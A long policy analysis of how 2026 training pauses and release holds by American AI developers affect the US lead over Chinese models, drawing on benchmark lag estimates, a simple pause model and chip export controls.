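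JPMorganChase's report on the two countries describes the United States as betting on frontier capability. China is betting on adoption, with cheap open-source models that are "good enough" and exports of whole technology packages, particularly to developing countries. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models and cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. If adoption matters more, a long limit on foreigners' access to American models could do more damage than a training pause, even if the United States kept its technical lead.

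Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), lists four fronts of competition: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first because the best models also attract the most customers. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and spreading cheap, subsidised AI abroad.

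The value of a technical lead is also unclear. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military dominance. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too.

The value of a short lead is clearest in cybersecurity. With an early version of Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Even a few weeks' lead is therefore valuable, provided that defenders use the time. A few weeks probably matter very little for economic growth, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.

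### A simple model of the lead

How a delay affects the technical lead depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. They can train on those models' outputs (distillation), use the models to write code, or study them to learn which ideas work. Let f be the share of Chinese progress that depends on access to new American models, and suppose that both sides otherwise advance at the same speed, so the lead stays constant.

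In a training pause of d months, American progress stops. Chinese developers continue, but without new American models they make only 1 − f of their usual progress. The lead shrinks by

d × (1 − f)

America's lead shrinks by the full length of the pause if Chinese developers can still copy enough from existing American models, because their progress then does not slow. This is quite likely in a short pause, since developers can keep learning from a strong model for months after its release.

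A release hold works differently if training continues. The best American model on sale stays the same while Chinese models improve, so the public gap, the lag between released models, narrows by between d × (1 − f) and d. The internal gap, between the best models each side has built, does not narrow. It can even widen, by up to

f × d

because the American developer advances at full speed while Chinese developers have nothing new to copy. When the hold ends, the public gap opens up again.

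Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks gives a d of about 1.4 months. With f at 0.3, the lead shrinks by 1.4 × 0.7, or about one month. The table shows the result in days for different values of f and includes a 19-day release hold for comparison.

| f | Six-week training pause: lead shrinks by | 19-day release hold: public gap narrows by | 19-day release hold: internal gap widens by up to |
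|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 8 | 11 |

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that the pause delays the next model by the full length of the pause and that all leading American developers pause at the same time. In June the internal gap probably widened by much less than six days, because Chinese developers could still learn from the American models that remained on sale.

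The most important assumption is that everyone pauses, and it did not hold in November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". That describes well what Anthropic risks against OpenAI and Google, but the same closeness limits the damage to the country. If OpenAI is two weeks behind Anthropic and keeps going, a six-week pause at Anthropic shortens the US lead by at most two weeks, because OpenAI then sets the frontier. Meta's delay of Muse probably did not shorten it at all, since Meta was not in front.

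In his essay, Zuckerberg also proposes a change that would increase f. He wants the authorities to rethink their opposition to distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", as Chan quotes him. He aims to keep American developers free to learn from others. But if Chinese developers can also distil freely, each American release helps them more, and releasing models faster does less to keep them behind.

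A pause can also protect the lead. Anthropic wanted the six weeks partly to guard its model's weights against theft. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal its way to the frontier overnight. Suppose the lead is six months and one theft would wipe it out. A pause that shortens the lead by about a month is worth it if it makes the theft at least 16 percentage points less likely (0.97 ÷ 6). That would be a large reduction for six weeks' work, but the threshold falls to 8 points if the lead is a year.

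### Can America regain a lost month?

Parrack thinks it can, because America's main advantage is computing power. He estimates that America has about nine times as much as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. By his estimate, 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

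At that speed, an American developer gains 0.9 months on its Chinese competitor every month and would make up a lost month in about five weeks. But the American lead would also grow by almost 11 months a year, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close. Something must be offsetting the advantage, perhaps copying, chips obtained despite export controls, or following being easier than leading. Parrack's estimate is for developers at equal capability, so it doesn't account for any advantage from following. Regaining a lost month would therefore probably take considerably longer than five weeks.

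Self-improving AI makes delays more harmful. If each model speeds up work on the next, developers will make more progress in a month next year than in a month today, and a lead of the same length will mean a larger difference in ability. This is the best reason to worry about even short training pauses.

Parrack also questions whether careful developers end up slower. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. A six-week pause that prevents a six-week emergency stop later would not reduce a developer's lead, though nobody can show in advance that a pause will prevent one.

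### Training continued during the June order

The economist Alex Imas has pointed out that training continued during the June order. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5, but it could still develop a successor, so in the simple model above, its technical lead over Chinese developers did not shrink. This is a strong argument against treating the June order as lost research time.

A developer that sells less because its model is held back may be able to buy less computing power later, which would make its next model worse. Anthropic counts revenue and access to capital among America's main advantages over China. The June order's effect was tiny. Anthropic spent about $54 million a day on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, so the estimated loss of $84 million to $140 million would have paid for about one and a half to two and a half days of it.

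A longer hold could slow a developer's research substantially. In the upper-bound case, where all growth stops during the hold, a 60-day hold would reduce revenue in each later quarter by about 22%. If the developer cut its research computing by the same 22%, and the square-root rule held, its research would slow by about 12%. Over a year it would lose about six weeks of progress, as much as in Anthropic's training pause. A developer with cash reserves as large as Anthropic's could spend them to avoid the cut, but a smaller American developer might have to make it.

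Holds and pauses also overlap in practice. When OpenAI held back Astra in August, its own researchers lost much of the model's help too, so Imas's reply does not apply to holds like that one.

The same distinction weakens Zuckerberg's warning about a month's delay. An executive order in June set up a voluntary federal review that lets developers submit a model 30 days before its public release, according to Captain Compliance. If a developer trains its next model in that time, it loses sales and perhaps some influence abroad because of the delay, but very little of its technical lead. Zuckerberg himself wants the government to see new capabilities early so that it can protect critical systems.

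Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, defended the June curbs by saying that the brief limits on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep …* (2026). A short lead is most valuable for this purpose. If foreign attackers cannot use a model for three weeks, defenders have three weeks to find and repair flaws first.

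The curbs may have protected little, though. Anthropic said that models still on the market had the same weakness as Fable 5, so a determined attacker could have used one of those. The order also shut out foreign defenders. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that on 2 June Anthropic expanded its Mythos access programme for selected organisations to about 150 members, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the order barred foreign staff at such organisations from using Mythos 5.

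### A longer lead as room for caution

Anthropic's answer to the China argument is to lengthen the American lead. In *2028* it says that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Losing one month would then use up only 4% to 8% of the lead, compared with a third of a three-month lead. The company also thinks that a close race leads developers to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Chip controls would therefore give American developers time they would not otherwise have for safety work.

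Amodei repeats the point in his second essay. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to restrain China, on chipmaking equipment, chip exports and chip security, and Mowshowitz agrees with him.

The weak point is that America does not yet have a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. A developer that slows down today gives up part of its current lead, while the longer lead depends on laws that Congress may not pass and on controls that China may get round. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* is sceptical that America can "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier research, and sees that belief as hubris.

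A large national advantage in chips may also be a poor guide to who leads at the frontier. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that China can match the leading American training runs if it concentrates enough chips in one developer. By the paper's estimate, China could do this for runs the size of xAI's cluster in Memphis, with about 100,000 chips, and possibly for the next ones of 300,000 to 500,000. By 2030, if trends continue, a single frontier model will need millions of chips, and concentrating enough of them will be much harder. So if America holds back its models, its advantage in chips may protect it better in a few years than it does now.

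Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules people have actually proposed would add perhaps 1% to 2% to American developers' costs. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and a 2% loss would reduce that advantage only to 9.8. The estimate is reasonable for reports and tests, but some precautions of 2026 cost far more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to computing costs. If every American developer monitored all of its work at that cost, a tenfold advantage would fall to about 8.3, which is still large enough to support the post's conclusion.

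### If both sides slowed down

A mutual slowdown would avoid the problem, because the lead stays the same if both sides stop for the same time. Anthropic's report *When AI Builds Itself* proposed something close to this on 4 June, eight days before the government's order. According to Fudan University, the proposal would apply only if leading developers in several countries, in practice including the United States and China, paused together and checked on one another. A developer that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. According to Captain Compliance, more than a thousand OpenAI employees and several leaders of other developers later signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" development.

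China's first public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and restrictions on China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

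Xiang's objection has some force because a mutual pause would freeze America's lead over China. If America also tightened its chip controls during the pause, China would end up worse off than before it. The campaign group Pause AI, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, answers that China should want a treaty if it guarantees that other countries stop too. That is plausible only if Beijing fears uncontrolled AI more than it minds staying second.

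The two governments have since discussed AI but have not agreed to slow its development. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in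 the written statements released after the talks.

The autumn's diplomacy does not oblige Chinese developers to delay any model, so it does not change the premise that they do not slow down. An incident channel could, however, make a later agreement easier.

Verification would be the hardest part of such an agreement. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a developer can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre, and outsiders can hardly detect a better algorithm. Fudan University notes that no uniform standards or independent inspection bodies exist yet, and that developers might finish several generations of models before negotiators finish a treaty. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check whether American companies keep their promises, but China would have to let similar evaluators into its own companies.

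A large enough American lead would give inspectors time to catch a breach of a pause. If the lead is six months and China secretly keeps training, China needs at least six months to catch up, or about eight and a half if f is 0.3. An inspection system that finds a large training run within three months would let America restart while still ahead. With a lead of two months, the same system would be too slow. Anthropic makes the related argument that talks with China on safety have the best prospects while America has a large lead. But China gains less from freezing a larger lead.

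### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks suspects that these proposals are a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for instance through rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. According to Fudan University's paraphrase, Sacks said that Anthropic compares frontier AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and that it is really asking the government to protect its position. He thinks the company wants to suppress cheaper open-source models.

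The timing of Anthropic's June proposal also made others suspicious. The company had filed confidentially for its share listing three days before the proposal and released Fable 5 five days after it. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or slow its competitors down. Altman had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

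Amodei acknowledges the accusation and says that Anthropic has pushed for regulation even when this led to charges of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". His main answer is that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. It also committed itself to embedded evaluators before any law required them. Altman's position has also changed. By the evening of 12 September, the day Amodei's first essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly backed pacing (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Competitors would be unlikely to support a plan that they expected to benefit only Anthropic, although all four companies could gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

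The charge fits rules that require an owner to withdraw a dangerous model much better than it fits a speed limit on using new models for research. The speed limit mainly restricts the companies with the best models, so it is a strange way for a leader to protect itself. Nobody can recall a downloaded open-weight model, and Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would therefore cripple American open-weight models and leave that market to China. Anthropic would lose little from a withdrawal rule because it keeps its own models closed.

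## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The harm from a month's delay depends on how long the American lead is. In 2026 researchers published estimates of that lead as different as three months and eight months. The estimates differ because the researchers tested different Chinese models on different tasks.

### From scores to months

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a test and finding the first American model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two models' releases.

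Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes scores that allow this calculation. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.33.
2. In February the best American model was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.22, slightly less than Kimi K3.
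3. On 5 March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55 and was the first American model above 157.33.
4. From 5 March to 16 July is 133 days, so Kimi K3 was about 4.4 months behind.

Another way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap in points by the rate of progress. When Kimi K3 came out, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.48 points, 5.15 more than K3. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap equals about 0.37 years of progress, which is again about 4.4 months.

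The two methods do not always agree so well. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take nearly seven months to close.

Scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If the true score is at the low end, GPT-5.2 Pro had already matched it on 11 December 2025, 217 days before Kimi K3. If it is at the high end, the first American model to match it was GPT-5.5 Pro, 84 days before Kimi K3. The lag could therefore be from about three to seven months, even if the American scores are exactly right.

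The same calculation gives these lags for the main Chinese models of spring and summer 2026:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to score as high | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.24 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 260 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19 May | 153.55 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 159 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.02 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 210 |
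| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 133 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.42 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 150 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 13 August | 155.18 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 189 |

Small differences in score can change the lag a lot. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.11 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro. If it had scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag would have been 245 days.

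The national lag also drops suddenly whenever a strong Chinese model comes out. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Qwen 3.7 Max, whose level an American model had reached 216 days earlier. Kimi K3's release the next day cut the lag to 133 days. The lag then grew by one day each day, reaching 161 days by 13 August, because no Chinese developer had released a better model. Estimates made on the day of such a release therefore understate the average lag.

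According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the same index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Kimi K3's gap was close to the smallest on record.

### The claim that China had caught up

Kimi K3 came much closer to the top American models on the Artificial Analysis index. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, so the same counting method gives a lag of 37 days, compared with 133 on Epoch's index.

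This encouraged dramatic claims. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the American lead was six to 12 months. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had weakened the consensus that China was at least six months behind, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Yet GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on Epoch's index.

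In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind American models, and more likely six. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because Moonshot had distilled it to some extent from other models. He agreed that the gap had shrunk when measured in months, but added that "the months are denser now", since models improve more in each one.

Even before GLM-5.2, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". On Epoch's index, however, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025, DeepSeek V3.2, was about seven and a half months behind. The two assessments may differ partly because some tests have become too easy. Two models that answer 97% and 99% of the questions correctly look almost equal, even if one is much better at harder work.

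### Tests that models may have seen before

A model can do well on a public test because its training data contained the questions, often with the answers. This can happen without cheating, because popular tests circulate online and end up in the text developers collect. Developers can also train a model heavily on tasks that resemble a well-known test. In both cases the score overstates how well the model will handle unfamiliar work. Private tests reduce the problem because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

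According to DeepSeek's own results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing body, found that it performed more like GPT-5 and put it about eight months behind. Epoch's scores also match the model with GPT-5 and give a lag of 260 days.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, were:

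| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Moving software to another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% |

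DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and more than 30 points behind on both non-public tests. But the widest gap was in cybersecurity, where CAISI took the tasks from a university's training platform. Keeping tests secret therefore explains only part of the pattern, and DeepSeek's model was probably also weaker at some kinds of work.

To combine the tests, CAISI used a statistical model from school examinations. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

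p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities to another scale, on which GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

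CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked them to get a particular outcome. However, it capped the tokens a model could use on some long tasks, which may disadvantage models that need many.

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index in October, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's gap to Claude Opus 5.5 grew from three points to 12 although neither model had changed. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on 23 October, 11 points more than Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 scored 58. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the new model was ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. On version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced four days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 still scored 58.

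Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version. It also includes more scientific research, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak. Kimi scored 34% on a test of research work done through a command line, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 37% on a set of difficult questions from many subjects, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. As with DeepSeek, the wider gap reflects both unfamiliar questions and a different mix of tasks.

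Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Artificial Analysis measured a slightly higher score, 67%, the best of any model it tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat Opus 5.5 on the public test DeepSWE, but trailed it by 27 points on Amazon's private tasks.

The choice of tests matters even more for trends over several years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that past models should not all be measured on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. As the leading models approach full marks on an old test, those behind them keep improving, so the gap seems to close.

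In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and forecast that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost constant at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

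### Coding, mathematics and cyberattacks

Chinese models compare best with American ones when people judge their work by eye. On the testing site Arena, users see two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 came first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, users would prefer Kimi K3's work to Fable 5's in about 57% of direct comparisons.

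Chinese models did not trail American ones on this ranking, but users mostly judge what they can see, such as a page's layout, and are much less likely to notice a security flaw or a mistake in a long proof. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Kimi K3 had mixed results even on the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, selected. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

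In cybersecurity, the gap depends on how long the task is. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 narrow skills. GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. The institute estimated that leading open-weight models generally lag by four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack.

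Kimi K3 showed the same weakness on long attacks. In a preliminary test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 was also given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, but it never gained full control of the target. The best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The two institutes did not estimate the gap in months.

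Cybersecurity results may be a weaker measure of general ability for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed hacking data before it released the model's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), so a low score on attacks could reflect that choice rather than weaker general ability.

Most rankings also ignore cost. Artificial Analysis reports its main scores at the highest effort setting, where a model may "think" for a long time before it answers. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at that setting and costs $10.04 a task. At its lowest setting, it scores 35 and costs $0.98. A customer with a small budget might get better work from a Chinese model that ranks well below Opus 5.5. In CAISI's spring comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most similar American model on five of seven tests.

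By December, taking cost into account no longer clearly improved Chinese models' standing against American ones. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

### The gap in December

Huxiu's figures from 8 December show the widest gap in points of any recent comparison. American models held the top ten places on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth.

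| Model | Country | Score on version 5 | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | 65 | 8 December |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 | 27 October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | United States | 57 | 8 December |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 | 27 October |
| MiniMax-M4 | China | 47 | 8 December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 27 October |
| GLM-5.4 | China | 42 | 8 December |
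| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | China | 32 | 27 October |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ranked second and third when they came out in November, so they must score at least about as high as GPT-6.2 Sol. That puts them roughly ten or more points ahead of every Chinese model. The most recent comparable figure for Qwen is from August, when Qwen 3.8 Max trailed by 150 days on Epoch's index.

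Raschka's 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro seems hard to reconcile with the model's 19-point gap with Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links the 93 days to Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro may score differently on the two indexes. A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in points if American models have improved very quickly, as they did in November.

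Huxiu also compares the 18-point gap between MiniMax-M4 and Fable 5.2 with a four-point gap in January. Much of that increase probably comes from the new tests. The increase since late October is more reliable because both figures use version 5. In those six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18.

### Z.ai's forecast of a Chinese Fable

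The founder of Z.ai forecast that China would have a Fable-class model before the first quarter of 2027. If "Fable-class" means as good overall as the original Fable 5, the forecast has probably come true. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 136 days after Fable 5 and more than two months before the deadline. It scored two points more than the newer Fable 5.1 on the older Artificial Analysis index. It is also well ahead of Amazon's Ergo in Raschka's comparison, and Ergo matched Fable 5 on the Progress Index 177 days after Fable 5, according to EconoTimes.

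The forecast looks much weaker for hacking, the ability that led the US government to act against Fable 5. No Chinese model has matched Fable 5 in a public test of hacking. Kimi K3 was far behind, and Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking skills of K3's successor.

Z.ai itself has not produced the model. GLM-5.4 trails both Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4, and EconoTimes reported in late November that GLM-5.5, expected that month, might not arrive until 2027. Anthropic has moved on to Fable 5.2, which no Chinese model comes close to.

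### Did the gap narrow during the holds?

Epoch's scores make it possible to follow the gap through the June shut-off.

| Period in 2026 | Best American model on sale | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 June | Fable 5 | Qwen 3.7 Max | 8.9 |
| 12 to 30 June | GPT-5.5 Pro | Qwen 3.7 Max | 8.2 |
| 1 to 15 July | Fable 5 | Qwen 3.7 Max | 8.9 |
| 16 July to 13 August | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 |

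The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed by 0.8 points on the day Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, equal to about 20 days of progress at the usual speed. It widened again when the model came back. No Chinese model caught up in the meantime. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the shut-off, but it scored lower than Qwen 3.7 Max.

The real narrowing of the gap came with Kimi K3, released 15 days after Fable 5 went back on sale. Fable 5's 19 days off sale can hardly have led Moonshot to build K3, its largest model. The limit on GPT-5.6 did not change the table either, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 Pro.

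As of 13 August, no American model had set a new record on Epoch's index since Fable 5. The leading score was by then two points below the earlier trend, or about seven weeks of progress. OpenAI's training pause in late July may have contributed, but the slowdown began well before it. OpenAI announced the restrictions on Astra only on 7 August, so they can explain very little of the slowdown.

The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened in autumn, even though Anthropic had paused general releases for part of that time. Earlier holds may have caused some of the widening, since models that developers have held back can be released close together. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining in November came too late to affect these scores.

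### What developers have not released

All these figures measure the public gap, which depends on the internal gap and on how long each side holds its models back. Let I be the internal lag, and let a and c be the time that American and Chinese developers keep a finished model before release. The public lag is then

I + c − a

Suppose Chinese developers' internal models are six months behind American developers' internal models, and American developers wait three months to release a model while Chinese developers wait one. The public lag is 6 + 1 − 3, or four months. If a government order makes the American developers wait another month, the public lag falls to three months, although Chinese developers have made no extra progress.

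The measured gap also depends on whether a hold comes before or after a model's launch. The June order interrupted sales of Fable 5 after its launch, so researchers still count from 9 June. If Washington had blocked the model beforehand and sales had first begun on 1 July, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have followed after 114 days instead of 136, and China would have seemed closer.

A longer hold could almost eliminate the gap between public models. If American developers had withheld every model after GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model in July would have scored 158.55, and Kimi K3 would have trailed it by 1.2 points, or about a month. The American developers would still have had GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 internally.

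In 2026, American developers held stronger models than the ones they sold, including Mythos in spring and the models that found weaknesses in cryptography. These examples don't show how large the gap was between the models they held and the ones they sold.

Chinese developers also have unreleased models, and outsiders know even less about them. If Chinese companies release their models soon after finishing them, perhaps to win users, the gap between the two countries' internal models is larger than the gap between their public ones. If they start holding models back for as long as American companies do, the two gaps will be about the same.

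## What sets the pace of Chinese AI progress

Chinese developers need computing power, training data, skilled engineers and money to build better models. A release hold can slow them only to the extent that these inputs depend on the newest American models.

### Chips at home

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, with some reversals, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

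Chinese factories make far too few chips to fill the gap. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites an analysis of product plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They also can't yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which feeds a chip data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

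Huawei's 4% means a ratio of 25 to 1, much larger than Parrack's estimate that America has nine times as much computing power as China. The 25-to-1 ratio compares two companies' output in one year, while Parrack's estimate covers whole countries. Chinese companies also use American chips, some of which arrive illegally. Anthropic mentions that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the ratio would be about 11 to 1 if Washington strengthened its controls. That study and Parrack's estimate use different methods, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of stronger controls.

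### Chips abroad and the November rule

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. In May, Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic said that export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed it.

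The Commerce Department then acted without Congress. BIS (2026) presents its new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster describe its main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China.
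- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent in the United States.

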